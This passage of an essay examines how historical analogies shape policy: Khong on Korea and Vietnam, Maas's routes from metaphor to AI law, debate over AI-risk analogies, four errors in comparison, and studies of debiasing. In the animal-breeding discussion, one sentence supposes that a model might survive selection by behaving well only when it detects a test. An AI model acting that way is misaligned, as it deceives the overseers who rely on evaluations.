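| Korea, 1950–53 | The United States defended South Korea, but China joined the war after American troops advanced into the North | Intervene without provoking China |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Vietnamese forces defeated a French garrison, and France gave up the war | Stay out or expect to lose |

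The Munich comparison could justify almost any forceful response, so it cannot explain why Johnson increased the bombing gradually when some advisers wanted to hit North Vietnam hard at once. The Korean comparison can, because it supported both fighting and restraint. Khong concluded that the Korean comparison had the most influence on the form of the intervention.

E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* makes a related criticism of the Munich analogy. People who use the analogy treat appeasement and resistance as the only choices and assume that appeasement always invites more aggression. They ignore that the two can be combined and that the war that followed had other causes.

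George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred the comparison with the French. In an October 1964 memorandum, he also listed ways Vietnam differed from Korea. South Korea had a stable government and United Nations backing for its defence, and it was resisting an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had a series of weak governments and was fighting a rebellion inside its own borders. These differences mattered to whether the Korean success could be repeated, but Ball did not persuade his colleagues.

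### Cause or justification

Officials may choose a policy for other reasons and then use a historical comparison to justify it. A comparison in a public speech is therefore weak evidence that it influenced the decision, because an official would make the same speech either way. Private papers written before the decision are better evidence. The evidence is also stronger if officials defended the comparison when colleagues attacked it, and if the comparison explains the details of their choice as well as its general direction.

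Suppose an official had an 80% chance of citing Korea in a private memorandum if the comparison had influenced the decision, and a 40% chance if the official only wanted to win over colleagues. Finding such a memorandum would double the odds that the comparison had real influence, raising an initial 50% confidence to 67%. If the details of the policy were also three times as likely if the comparison had influenced the decision, and the two pieces of evidence were independent, confidence would rise to 86%. These figures are invented, but they show why Khong's point about gradual bombing matters as much as the private papers.

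The evidence does not fully separate the effect of the Korea comparison from other causes. Even without remembering Korea, American officials had reasons to fear China, which bordered North Vietnam, supported its government and had tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964. Officials who knew only these facts might also have chosen to bomb gradually.

Private papers can suggest that a leader believed a comparison, but they may not show that it influenced a decision. The historian William Inboden quotes a letter that President George H. W. Bush wrote to his children on 31 December 1990, about two weeks before the 1991 Gulf War. Bush asked how many lives earlier force might have saved in the 1930s. He had little reason to pretend to his children, so he probably believed the comparison with the 1930s. But he had already sent hundreds of thousands of troops to the region, so the letter cannot show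 that the comparison led him to send them.

On 25 February he wrote in his diary that he did not want "another draw, another Vietnam". But within three days he had stopped the fighting with Saddam Hussein still in power, so a comparison can be on a leader's mind without determining what the leader does.

### Five routes from metaphor to policy

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, law and AI researcher Matthijs Maas describes five stages at which metaphors can affect a technology.

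| What the metaphor influences | One of Maas's examples |
|---|---|
| What people invent | Soviet ideology rejected comparisons between people and machines, and researchers there turned away from building human-like thinking machines |
| What researchers study | Comparing computer code with legal texts encouraged lawyers to study what software does to society |
| Which problems officials take up | Vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots" |
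| Which remedies officials consider | Calling AI a product suggests product safety law, which may miss dangers during development |
| How legislators and courts apply the law | Artists' lawyers call image generators collage tools, while others liken them to an inspector who measures works of art |

He also compiled an atlas of 55 analogies for AI. Some are about what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), and others about how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what it does to society. Only a few compare AI to earlier technologies, such as electricity and nuclear weapons. The atlas lists what each analogy tends to emphasise. "Black box", for example, draws attention to how little people understand a system, but it can hide the human decisions that went into making it.

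The last route is the easiest to follow, because a court has to say which comparison it accepts. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime and a court treats it like a search engine, the company that runs it may have some protection. If the court decides that the chatbot created the accusation, the company may have to pay. Maas points out that the second decision would make many chatbots much less profitable, since they often state falsehoods. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided two cases that might have clarified how far the protection extends to recommendation algorithms, but it did not settle the matter.

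A court could avoid choosing one comparison for all chatbots, since the same product could resemble a search engine in one answer and an author in the next. Section 230 protects a service that passes on other people's words. A chatbot does something similar when it quotes a web page, but not when it invents an accusation.

The earlier routes are harder to prove. For over a decade the American military called computer networks "cyberspace", a domain of war like land, sea and air. Maas links this to the military's growing role in computer security and the creation of US Cyber Command. The link is reasonable, but the military may also have chosen the word because it already wanted a larger role. Separating the two explanations would take the kind of evidence Khong collected on Vietnam.

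### When a comparison passes for evidence

Some critics object to most analogies for AI risk, including those used by people who share their concern about it. They argue that speakers and audiences constantly mistake these analogies for evidence, so listeners come away with a detailed picture of how future AI will behave even though nobody has offered a model that would justify it.

The critics' best example comes from Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk. In an interview, she repeated an art podcast's comparison of developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, but it could tear off its owners' faces as an adult, however well they treat it. The critics ask why she did not choose a golden retriever. A golden retriever is also strong enough to hurt people, and nothing in the comparison explains why AI should be more like a lion or a chimpanzee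 than a dog.

Critics of the chimpanzee comparison accept that it shows a careful upbringing can fail. It does not show that failure is likely with AI, so they want direct arguments about how AI systems work.

Defenders of such comparisons reply that nobody can examine systems that do not exist yet. Critics who expect future AI to be helpful because present models are helpful are also making a comparison, though between more similar cases. Stating a comparison openly at least lets other people criticize it. Defenders add that when people have no good model of a problem, a comparison can suggest what to look for. Comparing AI with climate change, for example, raises the question of who monitors the whole system. Even someone who rejects that comparison would benefit from knowing that climate science has large public networks of independent researchers, whereas much of the expertise on AI is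 in private companies.

The critics are right about what the chimpanzee comparison can prove, but their example also shows how a comparison can lead to a better argument. Chimpanzees raised kindly remain dangerous because their upbringing does not change what they inherited. Dogs are safer largely because people bred from the gentler ones for thousands of years. This raises the question of whether training an AI model is more like raising an animal or breeding one. Developers change the model itself and discard versions that behave badly, which is closer to breeding. However, a model might survive this selection by behaving well only when it detects a test. The argument then depends on facts about how developers train and test models, rather than on the comparison with animals.

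### Four errors

A comparison can go wrong in several ways, and the remedy depends on which error someone has made.

The simplest error is to compare technologies by their surface features. An image generator adjusts its internal numbers during training and does not normally keep a copy of each picture, whereas someone who makes a collage cuts up copies. People can overlook this difference and call generators collage tools because their pictures can look like mixtures of existing works. The comparison fits better when a generator reproduces a training picture almost exactly, as sometimes happens. A judge who relied on the look of the output would not ask what the system had copied and stored.

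People also carry over a whole comparison when only one feature of it fits. Data is like oil in that companies profit from controlling a lot of it. Someone who accepts this may also assume that data is interchangeable, like refined oil that can fuel almost any army, and judge whether a country is ahead in military AI by how much data it has. But a billion shopping records won't help a drone recognise a tank. Maas notes that the oil metaphor also makes it easy to forget where data came from and whether anyone misused it.

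The third error is to overlook a difference that reverses the effect. Computer security researchers have long published the flaws they find, because publication usually helps defenders more than attackers. Some people use this precedent to argue for publishing AI models that others could misuse. Suppose that publication multiplies attacks on unprotected targets by $k$ and allows a fraction $f$ of targets to protect themselves. It then reduces total harm only if

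$$k(1-f) < 1$$

As an invented example, if publishing a flaw triples the attacks but 90% of owners install a repair, harm falls by 70%, to 0.3 times its earlier level (3 × 0.1). If the danger is an AI system that manipulates people, there may be no repair to install. If attacks also triple in that case but only 5% of people can protect themselves, harm rises to 2.85 times its earlier level (3 × 0.95). The precedent fails here because too few targets can protect themselves, and its supporters can check how many can.

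The opposite error is to reject a valid lesson from a past technology because of a difference that does not matter. In interviews and focus groups, the FrameWorks Institute found that people who feared AI might "take over" seemed reassured when they heard that AI is not conscious, which is partly why the institute recommends the message. But Knight Capital's faulty trading software outpaced its operators without being conscious, and an AI system could do the same whether or not it is conscious. Consciousness would matter a great deal to the separate question of whether an AI system can suffer.

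### Whether people can learn to compare better

The remedy with the best evidence is comparing several cases. In 1983 Gick and Holyoak had some students read two stories with the same solution and describe how the stories were alike before trying the tumour problem. About 45% then solved it without a hint, compared with about 20% of those who had read only one relevant story. In 1999 Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Gentner reported that management students who compared two negotiation cases were nearly three times as likely to use the technique from those cases in their own bargaining as students who studied the same cases separately.

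These experiments show that comparing cases helps people notice and use a shared principle. But the researchers chose cases in which the principle was sound, so the results do not show that comparison protects people from a false one. Someone who compared three false alarms might only become more confident that AI is a fourth. Green and Armstrong's tests of structured analogies do not settle this either.

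There is less evidence that listing differences helps. In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to write down the likenesses and differences between a present problem and any past case that came to mind. The advice is sensible, but it rests mainly on their reading of history and their experience of teaching officials. Ball's memorandum on Korea was such a list, and it did not change the policy.

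Considering other outcomes may also help. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked people to explain how a hypothetical event might turn out. Those who considered any plausible alternative, not only the opposite one, went on to imagine further possibilities and made less biased judgements. Someone who expects AI to follow Y2K could explain how repairs might work for chatbots but fail for more independent systems. However, the study did not test analogies, and the exercise may help less when people badly want one outcome, as fans do when predicting their own team's result.

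Simply warning people about an error is less reliable. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes an experiment in which people who learned about overconfidence became less overconfident and negotiated much better. In another, people who learned about the tendency to attribute others' behaviour to character rather than circumstances showed it more strongly.

A more direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could give three groups of officials the same briefing on an AI policy and ask for their recommendations. Two of the groups would also receive a misleading precedent, and one of those two would list the differences between the precedent and the AI case that would change its lesson before making a recommendation. Comparing the three groups would show how much the precedent changed officials' recommendations and how much listing the differences reduced that effect.
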